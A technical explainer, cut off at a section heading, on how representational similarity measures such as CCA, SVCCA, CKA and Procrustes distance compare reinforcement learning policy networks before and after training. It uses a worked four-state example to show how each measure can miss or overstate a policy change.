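# Representational similarity metrics for comparing reinforcement learning policy networks before and after change

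## Policy networks, checkpoints and three ways to compare them

Representational similarity metrics measure how similar two neural networks' activations are when both networks receive the same inputs. Activations are the numbers that a network's units produce as it turns an input into an output. Reinforcement learning researchers use these metrics to compare a policy network, which selects an agent's actions, before and after a change such as further training. Common metrics include centred kernel alignment (CKA), singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) and Procrustes distance. Researchers adopted them from work on other kinds of network, mainly image classifiers, and agents differ from classifiers in ways that affect what a score can mean.

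### From observation to action

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives an observation of its environment and takes an action. The environment changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number that rates the current situation. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the field's key concepts, distinguishes the observation from the state, which is a complete description of the environment. For example, a robot might observe a camera image of a room, while the state would be the position and speed of everything in it. Papers often use "state" for both.

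The agent's goal is a high return, the sum of its rewards over an episode, usually with a discount that shrinks later rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. A final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, so reaching it sooner gives a higher return.

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. Most policies choose partly at random, and π(a|s) usually denotes the probability of action a in state s. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy. OpenAI's sample network for a simple agent has two hidden layers of 64 units each. The network receives an observation as a list of numbers. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant for each unit and applies a fixed nonlinear function. If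 the agent has a finite set of actions, the last layer produces one number per action, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. For example, if the logits for "left", "right" and "wait" are 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The agent then samples its action from these probabilities.

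For continuous actions, such as the torque on a robot's joint, the network instead outputs an average value for each action, and the agent adds random noise to it. In OpenAI's implementations of three common algorithms, separate parameters set the size of that noise, and they don't depend on any layer's output. In principle, training could therefore make such a policy far more erratic without changing any activations.

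Many agents also have a value network, or critic, which estimates the expected return from a given state if the agent keeps following its current policy. During training, the learning algorithm uses this estimate as a baseline to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, but the critic does not choose actions itself. In some designs the critic and the policy share their early layers, so a change in the shared activations may have more to do with predicting return than with choosing actions.

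### What "before and after" covers

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a network's weights at one point in training. Several kinds of change can separate two checkpoints of a policy network, and the simplest is continued training on the same task. More training does not necessarily improve the agent. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) followed agents trained on Atari games and simulated robots with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, and found that their representations could deteriorate during training, with activations coming to vary along fewer independent directions.

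Fine-tuning on a new task or reward is another kind of change. Examples include a robot policy that learns new manipulations and a language model trained with reinforcement learning. A language model fits the definition of a policy network well enough, since its observation is the text so far and its action is the next token (a word or piece of a word).

The environment may also change while the task stays the same, for example through heavier objects, new game levels or a different starting position. An agent's return can then fall even before its weights change. *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) separates the error caused by a shift in the environment from the error due to chance. For a fixed policy, running four times as many episodes roughly halves the chance error, which shrinks with the square root of the number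 of episodes, but does not reduce the error from the shift. Two checkpoints may therefore have different average returns because the policy changed, or because the tests used too few episodes or different environments.

### Weights, activations, behaviour

Two checkpoints of a policy network can be compared by their weights, their activations or their action probabilities. If the weights are identical, both networks produce the same activations and action probabilities on the same inputs. The activations and action probabilities may or may not match once the weights differ.

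Weights are the easiest to obtain but the hardest to interpret, because different weights can produce the same function. If two units in a hidden layer are swapped along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer adds the same terms in a different order, and the network's function doesn't change. A layer of 64 units has 64 factorial such orderings, or about 10 to the power 89. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys this and other transformations that preserve the function. With tanh, which many small policy networks use, one can also flip the sign of a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so logits of 7, 6 and 5 give the agent above the same probabilities as before.

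How much this distorts a comparison depends on whether the two networks come from the same training run. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) had to permute the units of one model to match another before merging the two, because independently trained networks have no common ordering of units. Two checkpoints from one run start with a common ordering, and small updates are unlikely to shuffle it, so weight distance is less misleading for them. But it still doesn't show which changes affect the policy's behavior. When two logits are nearly equal, a small change to one weight can switch the preferred action, while a large change to a unit that later layers ignore has no effect.

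Activations come closer to what the network computes. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher et al., 2025) defines a layer's representation as a matrix with one row per input and one column per unit. To compare two policies row by row, both must process the same fixed set of observations, called the probe states. *Population-size-Aware Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Games* (2023) compares policies meant for groups of N and N+1 agents in a typical way, by feeding both the same random batch of states, collecting each layer's outputs, and computing CKA between matching layers. Similarity measures vary in their formulas and in which differences they ignore, such as a reordering of the units.

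An agent's actions depend on both a layer's activations and the readout, the later layers that turn those activations into action probabilities. Yellapragada's master's thesis at New York University describes the network's function as the composition of the representation and all the remaining layers. If we swap the final-layer weights for "left" and "right" in the three-action agent, every hidden activation on every probe state stays the same. Any similarity measure therefore gives the hidden layers a perfect score, even though the agent now prefers right wherever it used to prefer left.

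The activations can also change while the policy does not, for example if we add a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, built on this idea to show that two networks with one hidden layer can compute exactly the same function and have almost uncorrelated patterns of similarity between inputs, while networks that compute different functions can have highly correlated ones. Adding more spare units widens the range of scores possible for a single function, up to a limit. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived the same double dissociation between function and representation for linear networks.

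These results show that such cases can exist, but they do not establish that ordinary training produces them. Both groups also found conditions under which a network's function constrains its representation more tightly. Braun and colleagues report that a network robust to noise in its weights has much less freedom in its representation. Theiss and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights that compute a given function leaves only one possible geometry, in which each feature is weighted by its contribution to the output. Whether an agent's training favors robustness to weight noise or small weights depends on the algorithm and its settings, so how closely activations and policy change together in practice has to be measured.

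A policy's behaviour can be recorded as its action probabilities in given states, the sequences of states and actions that follow, or the return. Return is the coarsest of these. As OpenAI's tutorial notes, several actions may be equally good in a state, so two agents can earn the same return while acting quite differently. Action probabilities are finer, and a policy divergence measures how much two policies differ by averaging the gap between their action probabilities over a specified set of states. It covers only those states. Networks can also solve the same task and still differ, as a small experiment by Theiss and colleagues shows. They trained networks with two hidden units on XOR, a task with four inputs in which the right answer is 1 when exactly one of two switches is on. Training from random starting points gave six distinct solutions in two families. All six solved the task,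 but the two families computed different functions, and their activation patterns were nearly uncorrelated.

Klabunde and colleagues conclude from the general literature that if two networks clearly differ in their outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the gap. When the outputs agree, the representations may or may not differ. For policy networks, the final-layer exception matters as much as the rule, because a change of preference among actions is often easiest to make in that layer.

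### Why agents have no fixed test set

Designers can retrain an image classifier as often as they like and still test it on the same photographs. As Wang and colleagues put it, in supervised learning the distribution of samples is fixed and the loss changes with the choice of predictor, whereas in reinforcement learning the reward function is fixed and the distribution of samples changes with the policy.

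Small differences between two policies can accumulate over an episode because the policy affects every step. The probability of a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in an episode, is the probability of the starting state multiplied, for each step, by the probability π(a|s) that the policy takes the action and the probability that the environment responds with the next state. Suppose an agent works in one room and never uses the door, but after further training opens it with probability 0.01 at each step. Averaged over the states of the first room, the two policies look almost the same. Over an episode of 100 steps, however, the new agent leaves the room with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent, so most of its episodes include states that the old agent never visited.

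Recording each checkpoint's activations as it runs in the environment produces two tables that describe different situations, so their rows do not correspond. Any difference between the tables mixes a change in the network with a change in its inputs. Using a shared set of probe states avoids this problem, but neither agent's episodes provide a neutral set. Probe states from the old agent's episodes include nothing from beyond the door. Those from the new agent's episodes do, but the old network had no training there. A similarity score therefore depends on which probe states are used.

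### What someone with two checkpoints wants to know

Typically, an engineer has copies of a policy from before and after a round of training, and wants to know whether the policy has changed, where in the network it changed, and whether the change will affect its behavior in situations nobody has tested yet. Test scores alone are a poor way to answer the third question. *Diff Mining* (2026) points out that after a language model is fine-tuned, it is often unclear what has changed, and a subtle change may appear only in contexts that are rare or that nobody thought to try.

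Comparing activations and comparing behaviour can lead to different conclusions about whether a network has changed. *PRISM* (2026) fed the same text through language models from before and after reinforcement learning. Benchmark results improved, but CKA between the two checkpoints stayed above 0.998 in all three models, on three kinds of input. *PRISM* interprets this as reinforcement learning working within a representational space that earlier training had set up. That may be right, but the comparison also averaged activations over all the tokens of each text, which could have hidden a shift confined to a few decisive tokens. The CKA score alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

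The most obvious advantage of layer-by-layer comparison over watching the agent is that it can show where in the network a change occurred. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) examined robot policies built on a 32-layer language model, comparing a version fine-tuned to output discrete action tokens with one fine-tuned to output continuous values. The two differed mainly in the final third of the layers, while the early and middle layers were nearly the same. Models fine-tuned on different sets of tasks, but with the same type of output, differed much less. These policies were trained to imitate recorded actions instead of maximising reward, and the comparison used cosine similarity between average activations, so the result may not carry over to agents trained by trial and error. A related method called "model diffing", described in the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026),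 is meant to give more detail. It breaks the activations of both models into many separate features and looks for the ones that fine-tuning added or altered.

There is some evidence that activations reflect changes in untested situations that a task score misses. *RL's Razor* (2025) took models that had reached similar accuracy on a new task, some through reinforcement learning and some through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and compared each with the original model on random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the task. On a nearest-neighbour variant of CKA, the reinforcement learning models scored 0.94 and the supervised models 0.56. The supervised models also showed more forgetting of earlier abilities. However, outputs can be informative on unrelated inputs too. *Diff Mining* found that small differences in the logits reveal what a model was fine-tuned for, even on text far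 from the fine-tuned behaviour. Comparing logits also doesn't require choosing a layer or deciding which differences to ignore.

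## The similarity measures and how to compute them

An engineer can compare two policies' logits directly because each logit belongs to a particular action. Hidden units have no such labels, so every similarity measure has to ignore some differences between two layers. The measures vary in which differences they ignore and how they weight the rest.

All the measures start from one layer's activations on the same n probe states, arranged in a matrix with a row for each state and a column for each unit. We call this matrix X before the change and Y after it.

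The matrix XᵀY has one entry for each pair of units, one from each network. Each entry is the sum, over all states, of the product of the two units' activations. The Frobenius norm of a matrix A, written ‖A‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks a matrix into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation. The stretch factors are the singular values, and their sum is the nuclear norm, ‖A‖*.

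### Four states and three networks

Suppose a layer has two units and we probe it with four states. Three patterns of activation over those states are enough to build the whole example:

u₁ = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2

u₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2

u₃ = (1, −1, −1, 1)/2

Each pattern has length 1 and sums to zero, and no two are correlated. Before the change, unit 1 follows 10u₁ and unit 2 follows u₂. The readout uses only unit 2, and the agent goes right if unit 2 is positive and left if it is negative. For instance, unit 1 might encode which of two rooms the agent is in, and unit 2 which side the exit is on. Unit 1 accounts for 100/101, or about 99 percent, of the layer's variance, although the policy does not use it.

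The example has two versions of the network after change. In the hidden change, Y, unit 2 follows u₃ instead of u₂, so the agent now goes the wrong way in the second room. In the overstated change, Z, unit 2 becomes 20 times as active, but the readout divides its weight on that unit by 20, so the logits and the policy stay the same.

| State | Unit 1 (all three networks) | Unit 2 before (X) | Unit 2, hidden change (Y) | Unit 2, overstated change (Z) |
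|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −10 |
| 3 | −5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 10 |
| 4 | −5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −10 |

A measure of policy differences would score Y as different from X in half the states and Z as identical to X. The numbers are artificial, but they make every score easy to check by hand.

### Differences that do not count

Most of the measures begin by centring the columns, which means subtracting from each unit its average activation over the probe states. Centring makes a score invariant to translation, so adding a constant to a unit in every state has no effect. Klabunde and colleagues list the other transformations that a measure may ignore:

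- A permutation reorders the units.
- An orthogonal transformation rotates or reflects the whole cloud of states without changing the distances between them. Permutations are a special case.
- Isotropic scaling multiplies every activation by the same positive number.
- An invertible linear transformation can also stretch some directions more than others, or skew them, as long as another linear map can undo it.

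The usual argument for ignoring invertible linear transformations is that the next layer can undo them. If that layer multiplies the activations X by a weight matrix W, then replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W leaves the product unchanged for any invertible matrix A. The overstated change is an example, in which A multiplies unit 2 by 20.

However, the readout does not always adjust. If training reverses the sign of unit 2 but leaves the readout unchanged, the agent takes the opposite action in all four states. The change is only a reflection, so CCA, CKA and Procrustes distance all still indicate a perfect match. If training instead adds 1 to unit 2 in every state, unit 2 is always positive and the agent always goes right, but centring removes the shift and the scores are again perfect.

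Two checkpoints from one training run usually keep the same ordering of units, so a plain squared distance, ‖X − Y‖² without centring or alignment, is useful alongside the other scores. It is 4 for both the reversed sign and the added constant, while ‖X‖² is 101. Its weakness is the opposite of theirs, because it also registers rotations and rescalings that the readout has cancelled out.

### Canonical correlation analysis

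Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for patterns that both layers contain. It first finds the weighted sum of X's units and the weighted sum of Y's units that correlate most strongly over the probe states. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁. CCA then finds the next best pair, requiring that each new sum be uncorrelated with the earlier ones from its own layer, and continues until the smaller layer has no directions left.

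In practice no search is necessary. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, describe a direct calculation. After centring, a QR decomposition of each matrix gives an orthonormal basis, a set of uncorrelated patterns of length 1 from which weighted sums can rebuild every unit in the layer. With Q_X and Q_Y for the two bases, the canonical correlations are the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y. The usual summary is their average,

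mean CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_p) / p,

where p is the number of units in the smaller layer. Some papers average the squares instead. Either version runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the smaller layer's patterns all lie within the larger layer's span.

For the hidden change, the basis is u₁ and u₂ before the change and u₁ and u₃ after it. The shared pattern u₁ gives a correlation of 1 and the other pair gives 0, so mean CCA is 0.5. The share of states with a changed action is also 0.5, but this is a coincidence, because mean CCA averages over directions, not states. For the overstated change, both layers have the basis u₁ and u₂, so mean CCA is 1. CCA therefore handles both cases well.

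Its weakness appears when the layer has many units. Kornblith and colleagues prove that if a measure ignores every invertible linear transformation, it gives the same score to all representations with at least as many units as inputs, provided that their rows are linearly independent. If X and Y are two such matrices, with n rows (inputs) and p columns (units), then adding p − n suitable rows to each produces square, invertible matrices X′ and Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is also invertible, and XA = Y. Since the measure ignores A, it cannot distinguish X from Y, whatever the two networks compute.

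Centring removes one more degree of freedom, so in the four-state example the problem begins at three units. Suppose the layer has a third unit, whose activations are 0.01u₃ before the hidden change and 0.01u₂ after it. Both layers now contain all three patterns, so mean CCA rises from 0.5 to its maximum of 1, even though the third unit's activations are weak and the agent still goes the wrong way in the second room.

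A layer can easily have more units than there are probe states. If a convolutional layer has 64 channels on a 7-by-7 grid, flattening it gives 3,136 units, so even 3,000 probe states are too few. For comparing the same layer at two points in training, *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) recommends treating each grid position as a separate row, so that 3,000 states give 147,000 rows and 64 columns. This provides enough rows, but it compares each position in one network with the same position in the other, so a pattern that moves across the grid counts as a change.

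Kornblith and colleagues also object that CCA discards the relative size of patterns, which tends to be consistent across trained networks. Two networks that share only their strongest patterns get the same CCA score as two that share only their weakest. CCA also becomes numerically unstable when some units are nearly copies of one another or hardly vary, and *No Representation, No Trust* found that PPO agents can drift towards such representations. Units that never activate on the probe states have to be removed before the QR step because their activation vectors are zero and have no direction.

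### SVCCA and projection weighting

Raghu and colleagues designed SVCCA to make CCA less sensitive to low-variance directions. Among other things, they used it to follow a layer through training by comparing each checkpoint with the final network. After centring each matrix, we use an SVD to rank its directions by variance and keep just enough of them to explain a set share of the total, usually 99 percent. We then run CCA on the reduced matrices and average the correlations to get a score between 0 and 1. Translation, rotation and isotropic scaling don't change the score, nor do other invertible linear transformations if they don't alter which directions are kept.

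Low-variance directions are cut because they are mostly noise. Raghu and colleagues offer some evidence that a few directions are enough: in an image classifier with a 512-unit layer, keeping only the 25 directions that SVCCA ranked highest gave nearly the same accuracy as keeping them all. But SVCCA found those directions by comparing two trained networks, and the test measured a classifier's accuracy, so the result does not show that an agent's low-variance directions are safe to drop.

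In the four-state example, SVCCA drops the unit that contains the hidden change. Unit 1 explains 99.01 percent of the variance in both X and Y, just over the 99 percent threshold, so SVCCA discards unit 2 and compares u₁ with itself, giving a perfect score of 1. The score is also uncomfortably sensitive to the threshold. If unit 2 were just 1 percent more active in both networks, unit 1's share would fall to 98.99 percent, SVCCA would keep both units, and the score would drop to 0.5. For the overstated change, SVCCA correctly gives a score of 1.

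Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, chose to weight the directions instead of cutting them. They had noticed that many canonical correlations between a layer and its final version kept changing long after the network's performance had levelled off. They interpreted those directions as noise and concluded that a plain average usually underestimates similarity. Their projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives each correlation a weight according to how much of the original activations its direction accounts for:

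PWCCA = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, where αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|.

Here hᵢ is the i-th canonical pattern in X, scaled to length 1, xⱼ is the activation of unit j over the probe states, and the angle brackets denote an inner product. For the hidden change, the weights are 10 for u₁ and 1 for u₂, and the correlations are 1 and 0, so PWCCA is 10/11, or 0.91. For the overstated change, both correlations are 1, so PWCCA is 1 whatever the weights are.

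The weights come from only one of the two networks, so the order matters. Comparing Y with Z gives 0.91 if the weights come from Y and 0.33 if they come from Z, where unit 2 is more active. A paper that reports PWCCA between two checkpoints should therefore state which one supplied the weights, or average the two results. PWCCA is also close to linear regression. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring the inner products and the correlations turns it into R², the share of X's variance that a linear regression on Y explains. For the hidden change, R² is 100/101, or about 0.99.

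### Centred kernel alignment

CKA compares relationships between states instead of matching directions. The matrix XXᵀ has one entry for each pair of states, the inner product of their activations, which is large if the layer responds to both in a similar way. YYᵀ holds the same information for the other network. If we write each matrix as one long list of numbers, linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two lists.

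Kornblith and colleagues show that the same number follows from products between units, which are much smaller matrices when there are more states than units:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), with centred columns.

CKA runs from 0 to 1. It ignores translation, rotation, reflection and isotropic scaling, but it is sensitive to the stretching of individual directions. Unlike CCA, it does not degenerate when units outnumber states. However, it has a sampling bias. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that even unrelated activations score above zero, and that their score rises as the layer gets wider relative to the number of inputs.

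For the hidden change, the only non-zero entry of YᵀX is 100, from unit 1, so the numerator is 10,000. XᵀX has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √10,001, and YᵀY has the same norm. CKA is therefore 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999. For the overstated change, ZᵀX has 100 and 20 on its diagonal, so the numerator is 10,400. The norms in the denominator are about 100 and 412, so CKA is 0.25. From these two scores alone, a reader would conclude that the first agent had not changed and that training had greatly changed the second.

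This happens because CKA weights directions by their variance. An SVD splits each layer into principal directions, each with a pattern over the states and a variance λ. Kornblith and colleagues express both measures in terms of these directions. Mean squared CCA adds up the squared overlaps between every pattern in X and every pattern in Y, with equal weight. Linear CKA adds up the same squared overlaps, but first multiplies each one by the variances of its two patterns. A direction with 1 percent of the variance in both networks therefore has a weight of about 1 in 10,000. In the hidden change, unit 2 loses its entire pattern, but the score falls by only 0.0001.

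A third change to the same network leaves unit 2 alone and replaces unit 1's pattern with 10u₃. The policy stays identical in all four states because the readout does not use unit 1, yet CKA is 0.0001. Mean CCA is 0.5, as it was for the hidden change, because one of the two patterns survives in both cases. CKA separates the two changes because it weights patterns by variance, but it gives the lower score to the one that leaves the policy unchanged.

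Such failures are possible whenever the readout relies on directions other than the largest ones. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) make the link to readouts precise in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. They assign each probe state a target number and fit the best linear readout of those targets from each network. The inner product of the two readouts' outputs measures how well the networks agree on that task. Harvey and colleagues prove that the average agreement over random tasks, suitably normalised, equals linear CKA if the fitting procedure penalises large weights, and mean squared CCA if it penalises large outputs instead.

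CKA and CCA differ because the penalties behind them differ. Reading a faint pattern such as u₂ out of X takes a large weight, which the penalty behind CKA discourages. The penalty behind CCA depends only on the size of the output, so faint patterns are as easy to read as strong ones.

But a policy has one particular readout, and an average over random tasks may carry little information about it. Harvey and colleagues suggest that comparing networks on a single chosen task could suit researchers with a specific hypothesis. For a policy, the obvious task is to predict the old agent's actions, coded as 1 for right and −1 for left. On that task the agreement between X and Y is exactly 0, because Y contains no trace of u₂. The best readouts from X and Z have proportional outputs, so they choose the same action in every state. This comparison gives the right result for both changes, but it requires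 deciding in advance which behaviour matters.

Adding a ridge penalty, κ, to CCA shrinks the contribution of weak directions and moves the score gradually towards CKA. Kornblith and colleagues derive a normalised version of this score, which for the hidden change is 0.5 at κ = 0, 0.80 at κ = 1 and 0.99 at κ = 10, and approaches CKA's 0.9999 as κ grows. Depending on κ, the same pair of networks can therefore look almost anything from half changed to unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues advise against the penalty for exploratory work, partly because it makes "similarity" more ambiguous. However, CCA and CKA are themselves two settings of that penalty, so neither is a neutral choice.

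CKA became popular largely because of one experiment. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers, identical in design but with different random initializations, and tested whether each layer's closest match in another network was the corresponding layer. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 1.4 percent for mean CCA, 9.9 percent for SVCCA and 11.1 percent for PWCCA. On transformers, all of the measures did reasonably well and CKA's advantage was much smaller. A measure does well on this test if it is insensitive to differences between training runs. Comparing a policy before and after a change instead requires sensitivity to small differences within one run, so success at matching layers is weak evidence that CKA suits this task.

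CKA can also use other kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two states are. The common alternative to the inner product is the radial basis function, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two states' activations. Its width σ, usually a fraction of the median distance, controls how much small distances count. The two kernels gave similar results in most of Kornblith and colleagues' experiments, so linear CKA is the usual choice.

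### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance takes the most literal approach. It rotates or reflects one cloud of states to fit the other as closely as possible, then measures the gap that remains:

d² = min ‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖*,

where the minimum is over all orthogonal matrices Q. The best Q comes directly from an SVD. If XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, then Q = UVᵀ, and the distance itself needs only the singular values. Unlike the scores above, Procrustes distance is 0 for identical layers and grows as they diverge.

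The raw distance depends on the overall scale of the activations, as *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) points out. If training doubled every activation in X and halved the readout weights to match, the policy would be the same but d² would be 101. For this reason researchers usually centre both matrices and divide each by its own Frobenius norm first. The formula then simplifies to

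d² = 2 − 2‖XᵀY‖*,

which runs from 0 to 2 and ignores translation, rotation, reflection and isotropic scaling, as CKA does. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, a benchmark of 24 similarity measures, list centred columns and unit norm as the standard preparation for some of the alignment measures. Published Procrustes scores are comparable only if they used the same preparation.

For the hidden change, XᵀY has a single non-zero singular value of 100, which becomes 100/101 after scaling, so d² is 2/101, or 0.02. For the overstated change, the singular values are 100 and 20. Dividing their sum by the product of the two norms, √101 × √500, gives 0.534, so d² is 0.93. Like CKA, Procrustes distance therefore understates the first change and overstates the second.

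The first mistake is milder with Procrustes distance, however, because the hidden change uses up 1 percent of the range of d² but only 0.01 percent of CKA's range. The nuclear norm in d² adds up singular values, while CKA adds up their squares, so weak directions lose less of their influence in d². Harvey and colleagues prove that a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average difference between the best linear readouts, but a small average difference does not always mean a small Procrustes distance. Procrustes distance is the stricter measure in that sense. But this guarantee is again about an average over tasks, and the readout of a particular policy may be an exception.

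Procrustes distance is also useful for comparing a series of checkpoints because, as *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) notes, it is a true metric. It therefore obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from checkpoint A to checkpoint C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. This means the total drift across a series is at most the sum of the distances between neighbouring checkpoints. The squared distance is easier to calculate by hand but does not obey the triangle inequality. An alternative that does is the angle arccos(‖XᵀY‖*), computed on unit-norm matrices, which is about 8 degrees for the hidden change and 58 degrees for the overstated one, out of a possible 90.

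Violations of the triangle inequality occur in practice. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) tested a common shortcut that subtracts the correlations from 1 instead of converting them to an angle. The shortcut violated the inequality for 17 of 1,128 pairs of networks in one dataset and for about 10 percent of 100,000 sampled pairs in another.

Two checkpoints normally have layers of the same width. If a designer has widened the network between them, adding columns of zeros to the narrower matrix is enough. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) shows that this padding is unnecessary because one can compute the distance from covariance matrices, which exist for layers of any size.

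### Comparing pairs of states and nearest neighbours

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain recordings. For each network, we compute the similarity or distance between its representations of every pair of states and list the results. We then correlate the two networks' lists. We can choose both the inner measure, which compares pairs of states, and the outer measure, which compares the lists. Klabunde and colleagues note that RSA's invariances depend on these choices. The original version compared the lists with Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the values.

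That choice greatly affects the result in the four-state example. The four states form six pairs, and I use the ordinary distance between the states in each pair. Before the change, the two pairs within a room are 1 apart. Pairs in different rooms are 10 apart if the exit is on the same side and 10.05 apart if it isn't. The hidden change swaps the last two values. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the distances before and after the change is above 0.9999, because 10 and 10.05 are almost equal. The Spearman correlation is 0.5, because it uses only the ranks of the distances, and the swap changes those ranks.

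Spearman correlation also gives 0.5 for the overstated change, which swaps the order of the two shortest kinds of distance. The score is the same whether the policy is now wrong in half the states or has not changed.

CKA and RSA use all pairs of states, including those that are far apart. The nearest-neighbour variant of CKA, CKNNA, uses only close ones. *RL's Razor* relied on it to compare language models before and after fine-tuning, and its source is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). We compute K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, centre both, and keep only the entries for pairs of states that are among each other's k nearest neighbours in both networks. The score is then a cosine, as in ordinary CKA:

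CKNNA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²), summed over the pairs that remain.

With k = 1, each state's nearest neighbour is the other state in the same room. The hidden change leaves these pairs intact, so CKNNA is 1. The overstated change stretches the layer until each state's nearest neighbour is in the other room, so no pairs remain. The formula above, which follows *RL's Razor*, divides zero by zero in this case. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) instead normalises by each network's alignment with itself, which gives 0.

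The size of a CKNNA score depends on k. When k is large enough to include all the states, CKNNA is the same as ordinary CKA. On one dataset of materials, *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* found that scores rose steadily with k but the ranking of models hardly changed. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* found that a trend towards alignment between vision and language models was clearer with a smaller k. A CKNNA score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives k and the number of inputs.

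### Cost and choice of measure

All of these measures take little computation compared with training an agent. With n states and p units, linear CKA needs three matrix products of about np² multiplications each, and no decomposition. For 10,000 states and 512 units, that is 2.6 billion multiplications per product, which takes an ordinary computer a few seconds at most. CCA and Procrustes distance also need decompositions whose running time grows with p³, which matters mainly for flattened convolutional layers. Raghu and colleagues describe a faster method for those layers, based on the Fourier transform, but it is exact only if the inputs include every shifted version of each image, and game screens with a fixed layout do not meet that condition.

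RSA and CKNNA compare every state with every other, so the time and memory they need grow with the square of the number of states. For 10,000 states, each network needs a table of 100 million entries, so a random subset of the states is often more practical.

The last two columns of the table below give the scores for the four-state example. A perfect match scores 0 on Procrustes distance and 1 on the other measures.

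| Measure | What it ignores | What it weights most | Cost | Hidden change | Overstated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | Shifts and all invertible linear maps | All directions equally | np², plus QR and SVD | 0.5 | 1 |
| SVCCA (99%) | Shifts, rotations, overall scale and low-variance directions | The directions it keeps, equally | As CCA, plus an SVD of each layer | 1 | 1 |
| PWCCA | Shifts and overall scale | Directions prominent in the network that supplies the weights | As CCA | 0.91 | 1 |
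| Linear CKA | Shifts, rotations and overall scale | High-variance directions, very strongly | np², no decomposition | 0.9999 | 0.25 |
| Procrustes (squared, unit norm) | Shifts, rotations and overall scale | High-variance directions, less strongly than CKA | np², plus one SVD | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| RSA (distances, Spearman) | Shifts, rotations, overall scale and anything that keeps distances in order | The ranking of distances between states | n²p | 0.5 | 0.5 |
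| CKNNA (k = 1) | Shifts, rotations, overall scale and pairs of states that are not close neighbours | Close neighbours that both networks share | n²p, plus a neighbour search | 1 | 0 or undefined |

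## Choosing the states and layers to compare

Every score in the table above depends on the four probe states. Suppose an engineer records probe states only in the first room. Unit 1 is then constant, so centring removes it, leaving only unit 2. For the overstated change, unit 2 has the same pattern before and after, so CKA rises from 0.25 to 1, which happens to be the right answer. For the hidden change, the two networks have identical activations in the first room. CKA is 1 and even the plain squared distance is 0, so neither score reflects that the agent now goes the wrong way in the other room.

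CKA also misses the change when the probe states come only from the second room. The hidden change reverses the sign of unit 2 there, which is a reflection, and CKA ignores reflections. CKA is therefore 1, even though the agent takes the wrong action in both states. The plain squared distance is 2, so it does detect the change.

The measured similarity between trained networks also depends on the inputs used to compare them. Yellapragada (2020), in *Are the proposed similarity metrics also a measure of functional similarity?*, trained image classifiers from different random initializations and compared them on three image datasets. One pair had a CKA of 0.77 on held-out images from their training dataset, 0.75 on a second dataset and 0.50 on a third.

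*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) computes CKA for many pairs of models on two datasets and correlates the two lists of scores. A high correlation means that the pairs that are more similar on one dataset are also more similar on the other, even if the absolute scores differ. An engineer with twenty checkpoints from one run could do the same with two sets of probe states to check how much the choice of states matters. If the similarity scores rank in a different order on each set, a finding such as "most of the change happened early" holds for only one set.

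### Whose states to use

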